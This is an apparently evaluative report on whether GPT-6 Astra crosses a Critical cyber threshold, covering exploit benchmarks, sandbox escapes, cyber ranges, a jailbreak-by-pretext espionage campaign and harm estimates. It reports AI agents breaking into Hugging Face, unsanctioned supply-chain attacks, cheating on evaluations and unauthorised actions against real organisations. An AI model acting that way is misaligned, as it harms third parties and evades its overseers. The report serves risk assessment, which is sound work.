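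On that reading, two kinds of attack could plausibly qualify within the next few years. One is a set of thefts from several large institutions or cryptocurrency exchanges. Thieves already have most of the methods for this and mainly lack the staff and the means to launder so much money. The other is a deliberate attack through a shared supplier, and the CrowdStrike accident gives a rough idea of what that would cost. Both could fall far short of severe harm as OpenAI defines it.

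An attack that destroyed trust in the records of several major institutions could reach the critical level. So could a practical method of forging digital signatures, if it became available before banks had switched to algorithms that resist it. Both are less likely than a large theft, and neither has a precedent for estimating the odds. They deserve separate scenarios in a threat model because they require different safeguards. Banks need clean copies and independent books to protect against corrupted records. They also need to adopt the new signature algorithms, and the developer needs to keep any forging method it discovers secret until they have.

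## Testing whether a model can break hardened software by itself

The exploit condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a model to find unknown flaws and exploit them by itself. Most tests cover only part of this. In some, the model is given a known flaw and has to write an exploit for it. These tests are easy to grade and repeat. In others, the model is given a current product and has to find a way to break in by itself. These are closer to the condition, but they cost more and make it harder to compare models. OpenAI used both kinds to assess Astra and compared the results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that it had rated High.

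### Writing exploits for known flaws

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the JavaScript in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the vulnerable source code, a short description, the patch that fixed the flaw and standard research tools, but no example exploit. V8's normal defences stay on. The benchmark divides the work into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code, through gaining control of parts of the program's memory, to running code of the attacker's choice. A grading program checks the harder steps with secret values that change on every run, so a model can't pass by claiming success or by copying a number from a published exploit.

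Counting the steps a model completes shows where it gets stuck. In results Lee and Brumley published in May 2026, four of the eight publicly available models they tested could trigger more than half of the flaws, but none managed to run its own code in the main comparison. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code for 18 of the 41 flaws.

In September, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested. A flaw counts in full if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. But OpenAI thinks Astra's memory of old flaws may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the 2023 flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different flaw from 2024. This can work because an out-of-date program still contains flaws that researchers discovered later.

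OpenAI therefore built a similar test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than Sol, while producing far less text. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit, although the test had supplied known flaws to work from. Those discoveries are better evidence for the exploit condition than the perfect score, because Astra could not have remembered flaws that nobody had reported.

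*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of software, with 898 tasks drawn from V8, the Linux kernel and 161 other projects. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the patch. To succeed, it must run unauthorised code on the target and retrieve a secret value, and an AI judge must confirm that it used the intended flaw, with no credit for partial progress. OpenAI ran an updated version of 869 tasks offline to reduce cheating and the risk of escape. It did so because its agents had broken into Hugging Face during an earlier run of this test. Astra outperformed Sol on this test too.

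ExploitGym's success rule excludes some relevant ability. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value in 226 tasks, but Wang and colleagues counted only 157 of these as successes because in the other 69 it had used a different flaw from the one it was given. The rule is sensible for comparing exploit-writing skill, but for the Critical threshold, a model that finds another flaw to exploit is at least as worrying as one that uses the flaw it was given.

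### Working without source code

In both benchmarks, the model can read the target's source code, but many companies never publish theirs. These companies' products account for 46.5 per cent of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited by real attackers, according to *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026). To attack such products, a model usually needs to reverse engineer them, which means working out what a program does from the compiled version that a computer runs.

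The SRE-Bench test uses 19 programs that specialists wrote from scratch and have kept private, so no model could have seen them in training. Writing the programs, their protections and the graders took more than 5,000 hours. The programs include network software, games, file compressors, imitation malware and firmware (the software built into a device). The specialists compiled them into 262 variants, about half with added protections against analysis. Each variant has six tasks, and a model must complete all six for the variant to count as solved.

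With no budget limit and no cyber safeguards, Astra solved 88 per cent of the variants on a single attempt. With four attempts at each, it solved 99.2 per cent at least once, compared with 68.7 per cent for Sol. Spence and colleagues caution that somebody without the grader would have to work out which of the four answers was right. This is easier when the answer is an exploit, because an attacker can often test it on a copy of the target.

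SRE-Bench deliberately leaves out exploit writing, so Astra's score shows that a lack of source code would be much less of an obstacle than it once was, but it does not show that Astra can break into closed commercial products.

### The expert-led tests

In the tests that come closest to the exploit condition, Astra attacked a browser and an operating-system kernel while OpenAI's specialists could supervise but not guide it. They could not, for example, point it to a promising part of the code or steer it away from dead ends. Astra had the source code, research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (helper agents that work in parallel).

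Astra took 29 hours to exploit the browser version that lacked some defences, and another 12 to adapt the exploit to the official stable release. Opening a web file in the browser was enough to let Astra run commands on the computer. This required escaping the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to keep web pages away from the rest of the machine.

The kernel exploit took 12 hours. It turned an ordinary user account into one with full control of the computer. An attacker needs initial access to the machine before using such an exploit, and a browser exploit is one way to get it.

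OpenAI's closest earlier test of Sol, VulnLMP, had a different outcome. Sol worked for days on hardened software, including browsers, and in the best cases gained some control over a program's memory. It never produced a complete exploit, which OpenAI treated as evidence that Sol was not Critical. Sol was weakest at judging which leads deserved more work and how to turn a crash into control. The two tests had different set-ups, so the comparison is rough. But Sol had the advantage that it could be redirected while it worked, which Astra's testers were not allowed to do.

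The main limitation of the expert-led tests is their small number. OpenAI describes one success against each target and gives no success rate. These results show that Astra can break such software, but not how reliably or at what cost.

A separate internal test, Sandbox Bench, covers more targets. Its 22 challenges are based on three kinds of software found in OpenAI's own systems: environments for running code, programs that read files, and proxies that control outgoing network traffic. Astra broke 10 of the 22 and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. The test is especially relevant to unauthorised action because software like this can form the first barrier around a working model. OpenAI says it has further layers behind this barrier and does not depend on it for security.

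### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark built from real phones, routers, databases, browsers and file-processing software. Irregular chooses the target's settings, the model's starting access and the goal, such as reading the messages on a phone, but doesn't plant flaws or tell the model where to look. The model proves success by retrieving a hidden value. Most targets are current versions, though some challenges use an older version with a known flaw.

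Nobody knows in advance how hard such a challenge is, so Irregular predicts it from features like how strong the defences are, how closely researchers have already studied the software and how many exploits the attack is likely to need. It then sorts the challenges into four bands, from Easy to Elite.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes an earlier round, in which Sol solved 19 of 197.

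| Predicted difficulty | Astra | Sol, same round | Sol, earlier round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 63% | 14% | 11% |
| Medium | 30% | 15% | 12% |
| Hard | 39% | 17% | 5% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All challenges | 38% | 15% | 10% |

Astra clearly improved on Sol, but the difficulty bands are only a rough guide. In the latest round, both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Sol's success rate on Hard challenges also more than tripled between rounds. Irregular warns against comparing results across rounds because the challenges change and attacks become easier as flaws and techniques become public.

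The zero in the Elite row is weaker evidence than it looks because the latest round had only seven Elite challenges. If Astra had an independent 30 per cent chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about 8 per cent of the time. The result makes it unlikely that Astra can usually break such targets, but doesn't rule out that it sometimes could.

Irregular also describes some of the successes. Astra found a previously unknown flaw in the latest release of a widely used open-source database and used it to run code on the server. On an up-to-date phone, it found a way for an app to change or delete text messages when the app only had permission to read them. It also exploited a browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox for that challenge. An attacker would need a second exploit to escape the sandbox in an ordinary installation.

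### How test results mislead

Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, usually makes test scores too high. One sign of it is that a model names a flaw nobody mentioned, as Astra did in ExploitBench. Another is a lower score on new material. Spence and colleagues tested for this by giving models a public compression program with about 200 altered lines. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, solved all eight variants, but only three of eight when the program was entirely new and of realistic size.

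Missing defences also inflate scores, which evaluators can detect by switching the defences back on. Wang and colleagues obtained their main ExploitGym results with several standard protections disabled. When they enabled the protections and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's 157 successes fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's 120 fell to 21. An ExploitGym score is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator says which protections were on. Testing only one component can also inflate scores. ExploitBench leaves on the defences of the browser component V8, but a real attacker would also face the rest of the browser's protections.

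A model will score too low if testers don't draw out its full ability, for example with better tools, clearer instructions or more time. This work is called elicitation. The clearest sign that it was too weak is a score that keeps rising as the model gets more help or time. On SRE-Bench, Sol solved 5.8 per cent of the variants on one attempt at medium reasoning effort and 55.8 per cent at the maximum. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the standard two-hour limit. The right kind of help also varies between models. Lee and Brumley found that reminders during the task helped GPT-5.5 but made Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro much worse.

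Refusals can also hide ability. When Spence and colleagues tested Astra with its public safeguards on, only 181 of the 262 attempts produced a result they could grade, largely because Astra often refused. It solved 149 variants, which was 82 per cent of the graded attempts but 57 per cent of all attempts. The lower figure reflects Astra's refusals as well as its ability. To judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, evaluators should test a version that refuses as little as possible.

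A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Sol scored 96.7 per cent on OpenAI's internal hacking puzzles, which the company has since retired. Astra has reached the top of ExploitBench and, with four attempts, nearly the top of SRE-Bench, where Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 98.1 per cent. These tests can still show that a weaker model falls short, but they can't measure how much more capable Astra's successors are. Models still have room to improve on Sandbox Bench and FrontierCyber.

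Faulty grading can make a model look more or less capable than it is. OpenAI also uses SEC-bench Pro, which requires a model to find and demonstrate flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI found that the public grader could not reliably distinguish crashes caused by the intended flaw from other crashes, so it added an AI agent to check. An assessor should read a sample of the successes and failures before relying on an automatic score.

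### Do a browser and a kernel count as "many" hardened systems?

OpenAI found that Astra broke hardened software, while Irregular found that it broke no "fully hardened" target. The two tests used different targets and different conditions. OpenAI gave Astra web access and dozens of helpers for up to 41 hours, whereas Irregular kept it off the public internet and set a fixed budget for each challenge. Astra might have broken some of Irregular's harder targets with OpenAI's set-up, but nobody has reported trying this.

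OpenAI's browser result is the stronger of the two because Astra escaped a sandbox, while Irregular ran its test with the sandbox switched off. But OpenAI has not named the browser or the kernel, or published their detailed settings, so outsiders can't check how well defended the targets were. Withholding these details is reasonable while some users may not have installed the patches. The maintainers of both products could check, because OpenAI has sent them its findings. An assessor should ask them how serious they think the exploits were.

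"Many" is harder to defend, because only two of the products in these tests were clearly both complete and hardened. Astra also broke databases, phones and a range of smaller programs, but these count only if they were hardened too, and Irregular's conclusion suggests they were not fully hardened.

There is a good argument that testing a model on two targets, browsers and kernels, is enough. Both are among the most closely studied software in the world, and Google pays $10,000 for a working V8 exploit even when the flaw is already public. A model that can break them should be able to break most other software. FrontierCyber casts some doubt on this because it suggests that skill against one difficult target doesn't guarantee success against easier ones. Astra failed 37 per cent of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, although a larger budget might have changed that.

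OpenAI has shown that Astra can break two hardened systems and several other widely used products, which falls short of "many" hardened systems if the word is taken literally. The company was still right to treat the model as Critical, because tests give only a lower bound on ability, and a developer that waited for a dozen such exploits would go without the required safeguards in the meantime. OpenAI could make its next decision easier to check by choosing about ten types of product in advance, testing the current release of each with its normal protections and the same budget, and publishing how many the model broke.

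### Industrial and banking systems

None of the tests described here used an industrial control system or a bank's payment system, although OpenAI's threat model includes both industrial control and international finance. The closest targets were the firmware in SRE-Bench, which runs on a simulated security chip, and the databases in FrontierCyber, which resemble software that banks use.

Utilities and banks use ordinary browsers, operating systems and databases, so an exploit for one of these could give an attacker a way into their offices. It is harder to predict whether a model could then exploit the specialised software that runs a substation or settles payments. Much of that software is old and has had less scrutiny than a browser, which should make flaws easier to find. But its source code is often secret, and a model may need the right hardware to test an exploit. Existing results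 don't show which of these effects is stronger.

Irregular plans to add embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) to FrontierCyber. With the manufacturers' agreement, Irregular could also include a few industrial controllers and a payment gateway under the same rules. Adding these would test the "critical systems" part of OpenAI's threshold much more directly than adding another browser would.

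## Testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself

A model that writes excellent exploits may still be unable to run a whole attack. The attacker also has to explore an unfamiliar network, decide what is worth reaching, steal passwords, move between machines and recover when something fails. The attack condition in OpenAI's Critical threshold covers this broader ability because it requires the model to carry out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

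Evaluators use cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. Much of the public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI at first adapted public hacking puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

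### AISI's first two ranges

AISI's first range study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, used two simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. The Last Ones is a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected database. AISI divides this attack into 32 steps. The second range, Cooling Tower, tests a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

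The study compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 at fixed budgets of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With 10 million tokens on the company network, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off. An attacker needs no technical skill to buy more tokens, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85.

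Step counts can make a model look closer to success than it is. The best run in the study completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 per cent. AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43 per cent. It has since raised its estimate for the whole attack to 20 hours, so measuring progress by expert time is rough too.

Models did much worse on the industrial range. The most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and no run completed more than three.

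These results went out of date within months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It still failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the range, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later saved version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

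| Model | The Last Ones: average steps (of 32) | The Last Ones: complete runs | Cooling Tower: complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | None | None |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 | None |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | Not given |

Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. They still show that industrial steps are not beyond current models. An assessor who relied on the first study's average of fewer than two steps would have badly underestimated a model released only weeks after the newest ones in that study.

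The last row of the table matters because anyone can download Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and remove its safeguards. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by AISI and its American counterpart, found it well below the leading models on both exploits and The Last Ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of national AI capability, gives the leading American models an average of 28.5 steps. But Kimi K3 did complete one run, so the ability to attack a weakly defended company network from start to finish is no longer limited to models whose developers can monitor them. Before that test, AISI estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading ones in hacking ability.

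### Zero Energy

The Last Ones has a planted route and weak defences, so solving it doesn't satisfy the part of the attack condition about hardened targets. AISI therefore built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest of them. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company's IT network, so a model can solve it without accessing a power station's controls.

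AISI planted no route into the target. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps, following many recommended defensive practices, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026 and also rates as Critical.

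| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to challenge models for much longer.

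The models also formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, a way of working that AISI had not seen on its ranges before. This is relevant to whether an attack is "novel", the hardest part of the attack condition to test. A model on a range with a planted route may only be finding what the designers left for it, but on Zero Energy it had to discover a route that the designers did not know about. A strict assessor could still ask whether the methods were new or whether the model combined known techniques in an unplanned order. Such a combination seems sufficient, since human attackers rarely do more.

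AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. That conclusion is reasonable, and the range is better evidence for the attack condition than anything OpenAI published with Astra in September. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would win twelve times in a row only about once in twenty, so twelve straight wins make it likely that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat Zero Energy nearly every time. But Zero Energy is one network, and the wins are much weaker evidence about other companies' networks, which will have different software and different mistakes.

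The test conditions also favoured the models. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, as a test of ability requires, so the result is a poor guide to what a member of the public could do. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. An attacker using the public version would have to get past those refusals and the company's monitoring for hours, but someone who stole the model, or an internal agent running without the safeguards, would not have to.

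A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) calls this a head start. Its importance depends on how much work it saved the models, which repeating the runs without the error would show. Until then, Zero Energy is stronger evidence that Astra can take over a well-configured network from inside than that it can break in with no initial access. An assessor should also ask why any of GPT-6 Astra's runs did not finish, because excluding runs in which the model ran out of time would inflate its success rate, while excluding crashed runs would be harmless.

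The most serious limitation of the test is that no security team was watching the network. The models could try anything, for any length of time, without someone locking an account or disconnecting a machine.

### Irregular's scenarios and the problem of stealth

Irregular, the company that tested Astra on real phones and databases, also has a benchmark for longer operations, CyScenarioBench. Sol averaged 27 per cent on it and Astra averaged 59 per cent. Astra also solved a scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved in Irregular's tests.

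Irregular tests individual skills separately, in what it calls Atomic Challenges, and the differences there are much smaller:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra scored twice as high as Sol on whole scenarios, although Sol already had most of the skills. Small gains in reliability can explain this because they compound over a long attack. In a hypothetical ten-step operation, a model that succeeds at each step 88 per cent of the time finishes the whole operation 28 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent per step, it finishes 60 per cent of the time. A model can therefore go from occasional to frequent success without learning anything dramatically new, and tests of separate skills would give little warning of the change.

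The evasion result deserves more attention than the rise in the average. Astra became much better at completing attacks but no better at avoiding detection. In an attack on many power companies, one company that discovers the intrusion can alert the others, so a model that fails half of its evasion tests would be risky to use. AISI could not have seen this weakness on Zero Energy, where noisy activity carried no penalty.

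Older evidence supports the same conclusion. In March 2026 the NCSC said that attacks by the models of that time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect (cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*). In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested AI systems on several open ranges and found that they could alter their attack code to get past a machine's defences but still left warning signals. It also judged them far from reliable at carrying out whole attacks, because results varied widely between runs and the systems struggled with long sequences of steps after a break-in. Astra has made the judgement about reliability out of date for undefended networks, but it is much less clear whether the finding about warning signals is also out of date.

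### Tests with industrial equipment

Cooling Tower is AISI's only published industrial range, and Mythos Preview's three complete runs on it are more informative than any result on an office network. But a seven-step simulation is very different from a working plant. The most realistic target in a public exercise so far was a model of a water treatment plant at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre. The model combines computers with a simulated physical process.

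Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025 to reproduce known attacks and show defenders where the plant was weak. PNNL estimates that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers say in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that the attack sequences had more than 100 steps.

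This exercise gave the model far more help than Zero Energy did, so having more steps doesn't necessarily make it a harder test. A person gave Claude a written description of the attack to reproduce, and PNNL had already built tools for some of the actions. Claude had to turn the description into working steps. The exercise doesn't test the attack condition, which requires the model to choose the strategy itself.

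Claude improvised when one of PNNL's tools for getting around a Windows security feature proved unreliable, replacing it with another known technique. This is useful evidence that a model now more than a year old could keep going when a tool failed. But gaining extra rights on a Windows computer is IT work, and neither account describes Claude working out for itself what a change to the treatment process would do. The exercise doesn't show whether a model can learn enough about a plant to do lasting harm.

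The exercise does show that the system saves labour. PNNL's researchers say it takes about an hour to rebuild the methods in a leaked criminal handbook and check that they work, which once took an expert 20 to 30 days. An attacker who wanted to rehearse a published industrial attack could save time in the same way, provided they had something realistic to rehearse on, such as the government laboratory PNNL used.

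Models have also done well on industrial hacking puzzles. Alias Robotics, a security company, says its AI agent briefly led a 2025 contest run by Dragos and finished sixth, solving 32 of 34 challenges. The tasks included industrial communication protocols and the programs that run controllers. The company is describing its own product, but a contest ranking is fairly hard to exaggerate. The result supports the view that lack of general knowledge about industrial equipment is no longer much of an obstacle. However, puzzles have set answers, and solving one doesn't involve predicting how a particular pump or turbine will respond.

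The US Department of Energy has since built a platform called Stormbreaker that could provide better evidence. It lets users change one feature of a test at a time, such as the model's tools or instructions, and measure the effect. Infrastructure operators can use it to study attacks as well as defence. It can also make a scenario harder until the model fails, which is especially useful for judging a model against a threshold, because a single pass or fail result doesn't show how much margin remains.

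### A real campaign run largely by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers broke into a small number of them. They got Claude to do the work by telling it that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company, and by splitting the operation into tasks that each looked harmless.

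Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether Claude should move from exploring a network to exploiting it. Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces for others to check its account against, and outsiders cannot easily verify the percentage.

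The estimate measures the model's share of the work, not of the difficulty, and the remaining 10 to 20 per cent included the decisions on which the operation depended. This campaign would not have met the attack condition in OpenAI's definition, because people approved each stage rather than only setting a goal. The automation could still have been very valuable to the attackers. If they were limited by skilled labour, cutting the labour needed for each operation by 80 per cent would let the same team run five times as many operations, and cutting it by 90 per cent would allow ten times as many.

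Claude also made mistakes. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to spend time checking its results. On a test range, the grader catches such false claims automatically. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A year later, Astra succeeded in every finished run on a more strongly secured simulated network without anyone checking its work, which is good reason to think the obstacle has shrunk. But the 2025 campaign targeted real organisations, and most of them kept the attackers out despite the automation. Both kinds of evidence are needed, because a simulated network can isolate what the model does alone, while a real campaign shows how often such work succeeds against targets that nobody designed for a test.

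Real campaigns also show that results from cyber ranges can transfer to live networks. Intruders used Claude inside the network of Monterrey's water utility, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without permission.

### What a range leaves out

How much a missing feature matters depends on which service an assessor is worried about:

| Missing from most ranges | Weakens the inference most for | Matters less for |
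|---|---|---|
| Defenders who watch and respond | Large banks and power companies | Small water utilities and wind or solar sites with nobody on duty |
| A realistic physical process | Damaging grid equipment or contaminating water | Theft, or locking operators out of exposed controllers |
| Recovery after the attack | A blackout that lasts for weeks | Theft of data, which the victim cannot reverse |
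| Many targets at once | A regional blackout | A break-in at one large utility |

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack involves 30 actions that might raise an alarm, and that defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing and stopping the intruder at each one. About one attack in five would get through, although the same attack would succeed every time on a test network without defenders. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports tests in which an automated defender closed off parts of the network during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 per cent, depending on the set-up. The company sells such technology, and the results vary too widely to justify applying any single figure to a real network.

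An attacker that sets off alarms can partly make up for it by working fast. An alarm at midnight on Saturday is little use if nobody reads it until Monday, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would have been over by Sunday afternoon. AISI said in April that it planned to add active monitoring and real-time response to its ranges. Until it publishes results from such ranges, Zero Energy supports a fairly confident judgement about organisations that monitor their networks badly, but a much weaker one about those that monitor them well.

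On an IT range, the attacker's final goal is to take over the network. At a power company, doing so roughly completes the first of an industrial attack's two stages, and Zero Energy provides no evidence about the second, which targets the physical process. This gap is the strongest reason not to treat Astra's results as proof that it could black out a city. Simpler disruption takes little knowledge of the process, however, so the gap is a weak reason to dismiss that danger.

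A range stops when the model reaches its goal, so it doesn't test whether the operator can recover. By that standard, the attackers who stopped a turbine in Poland in 2025 succeeded completely, although no customer lost heat. Ranges also don't penalise mistakes such as accidentally stopping a machine while exploring a control network, so AISI's ranges would not distinguish a careful run from a reckless one if both reached the goal.

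At $168 a run, twenty attacks on networks like Zero Energy would cost about $3,400 in model usage, so computing costs are unlikely to limit an attacker who wants to hit twenty utilities. But in a regional attack, a model would have to stay hidden in many networks for weeks and then act in all of them at once, which no range described here requires.

Some features of cyber ranges, such as token limits, make models look weaker than they are. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million-token limit. These features don't cancel out the lack of defenders, which makes models look stronger. The two affect different parts of the estimate, and nobody knows whether their effects are similar in size.

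A better test for infrastructure would start the model in a utility's office network and ask it to interrupt service, with only the documents it found there to describe the equipment. The range would include people who could respond as plant staff do and a control system connected to a simulated process. The evaluator would measure how long customers lost service rather than count the steps the model completed. PNNL's water plant suggests that most of the necessary equipment already exists. Many runs would be expensive, but even ten would be more relevant to OpenAI's infrastructure scenario than another hundred on an office network alone.

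These tests don't measure whether a model would attack without being asked, because the evaluator orders the attack. AISI examines this separately, and reported in September that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through one of its suppliers, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so an assessor should check that a model reached its goal by attacking the simulated network rather than by exploiting the test. During one of AISI's routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A developer therefore has to contain a model before testing this ability.

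## Estimating the harm and how likely it is

Tests show what a model can do to software and simulated networks. To judge the danger from these results, an assessor has to estimate how much damage a successful attack would do and how often attacks would succeed. The assessor also has to decide how much harm counts as catastrophic, and the monetary thresholds in published definitions differ by a factor of at least 200.

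### Three definitions of catastrophe

OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires by far the most damage. *California SB 53* (2025) sets a much lower threshold, defining a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set its harm threshold at 100 deaths or $1 billion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced that threshold, and the two states now share one definition, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

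| | OpenAI's severe harm | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| People | Thousands dead or gravely injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | More than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property |
| Single incident required | Not stated | Yes |
| Cyberattacks covered | Misuse and unauthorised action | Only attacks with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" |

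The last row matters more than the amounts because, under the state definition, a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out essentially alone. A criminal who directs a model through every stage of an attack on a water system could kill hundreds of people without meeting the cyberattack part of the definition. The definition also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user, so it fits unauthorised action by a model much better than misuse. New York's law does not specify how much supervision is "meaningful". Lawyers could argue either way about whether the attacks by spies who used Claude in 2025 would count, since the spies made only a few decisions in each one.

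The word "property" also narrows the state definition. Stolen money is plainly lost property, but a factory's lost sales during a blackout may not be. OpenAI's definition counts economic damage of any kind, so an assessor who uses both needs separate figures for destroyed or stolen property and for lost business.

### What past failures cost

The August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada is a useful reference because it was large and accidental. The two governments' joint investigation cited estimates that it cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that it caused about 90 excess deaths in New York City alone.

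A longer outage did far more damage in February 2021, when a winter storm in Texas left more than 10 million people without power, some for days. The state's health department counted 246 deaths from the storm, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated losses of $80 billion to $130 billion. These figures include harm from the cold itself, such as burst pipes, so they overstate the harm the same outage would have done in mild weather.

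The costliest known cyberattack is NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in June 2017 through updates to a Ukrainian accounting program. It destroyed data at companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, so a similar program using an unknown flaw might have reached many more computers.

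### What the loss scenarios assume

*Business Blackout* (2015), by the insurance market Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge's Centre for Risk Studies, models a larger attack, which physically damages 50 generators in the northeastern United States. Nearly 700 generators supply the region, but the damage sets off a wider failure that leaves 93 million people without power. The scenario costs the US economy $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in its most extreme version. Lloyd's expects deaths to rise as safety systems fail, and water supplies to be disrupted as electric pumps stop.

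Lloyd's estimate depends mainly on the assumption that attackers can destroy that much equipment, but no publicly reported attack on a power grid has destroyed even one large generator. The estimated cost per person is easier to defend. It is about $2,600, compared with $80 to $200 for the 2003 blackout and roughly $10,000 for the Texas one. That is plausible for a long outage but would be far too high for a one-day outage.

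If the whole area in the Lloyd's scenario had the same death rate as New York City in the 2003 blackout, roughly 1,000 people would die (90 deaths among 8 million residents, scaled up to 93 million). The city was dark for little more than a day, so an outage several times as long could kill thousands. These estimates assume that deaths rise in proportion to the length of the outage and that the rest of the region resembles a dense city in August. Either assumption could be badly wrong.

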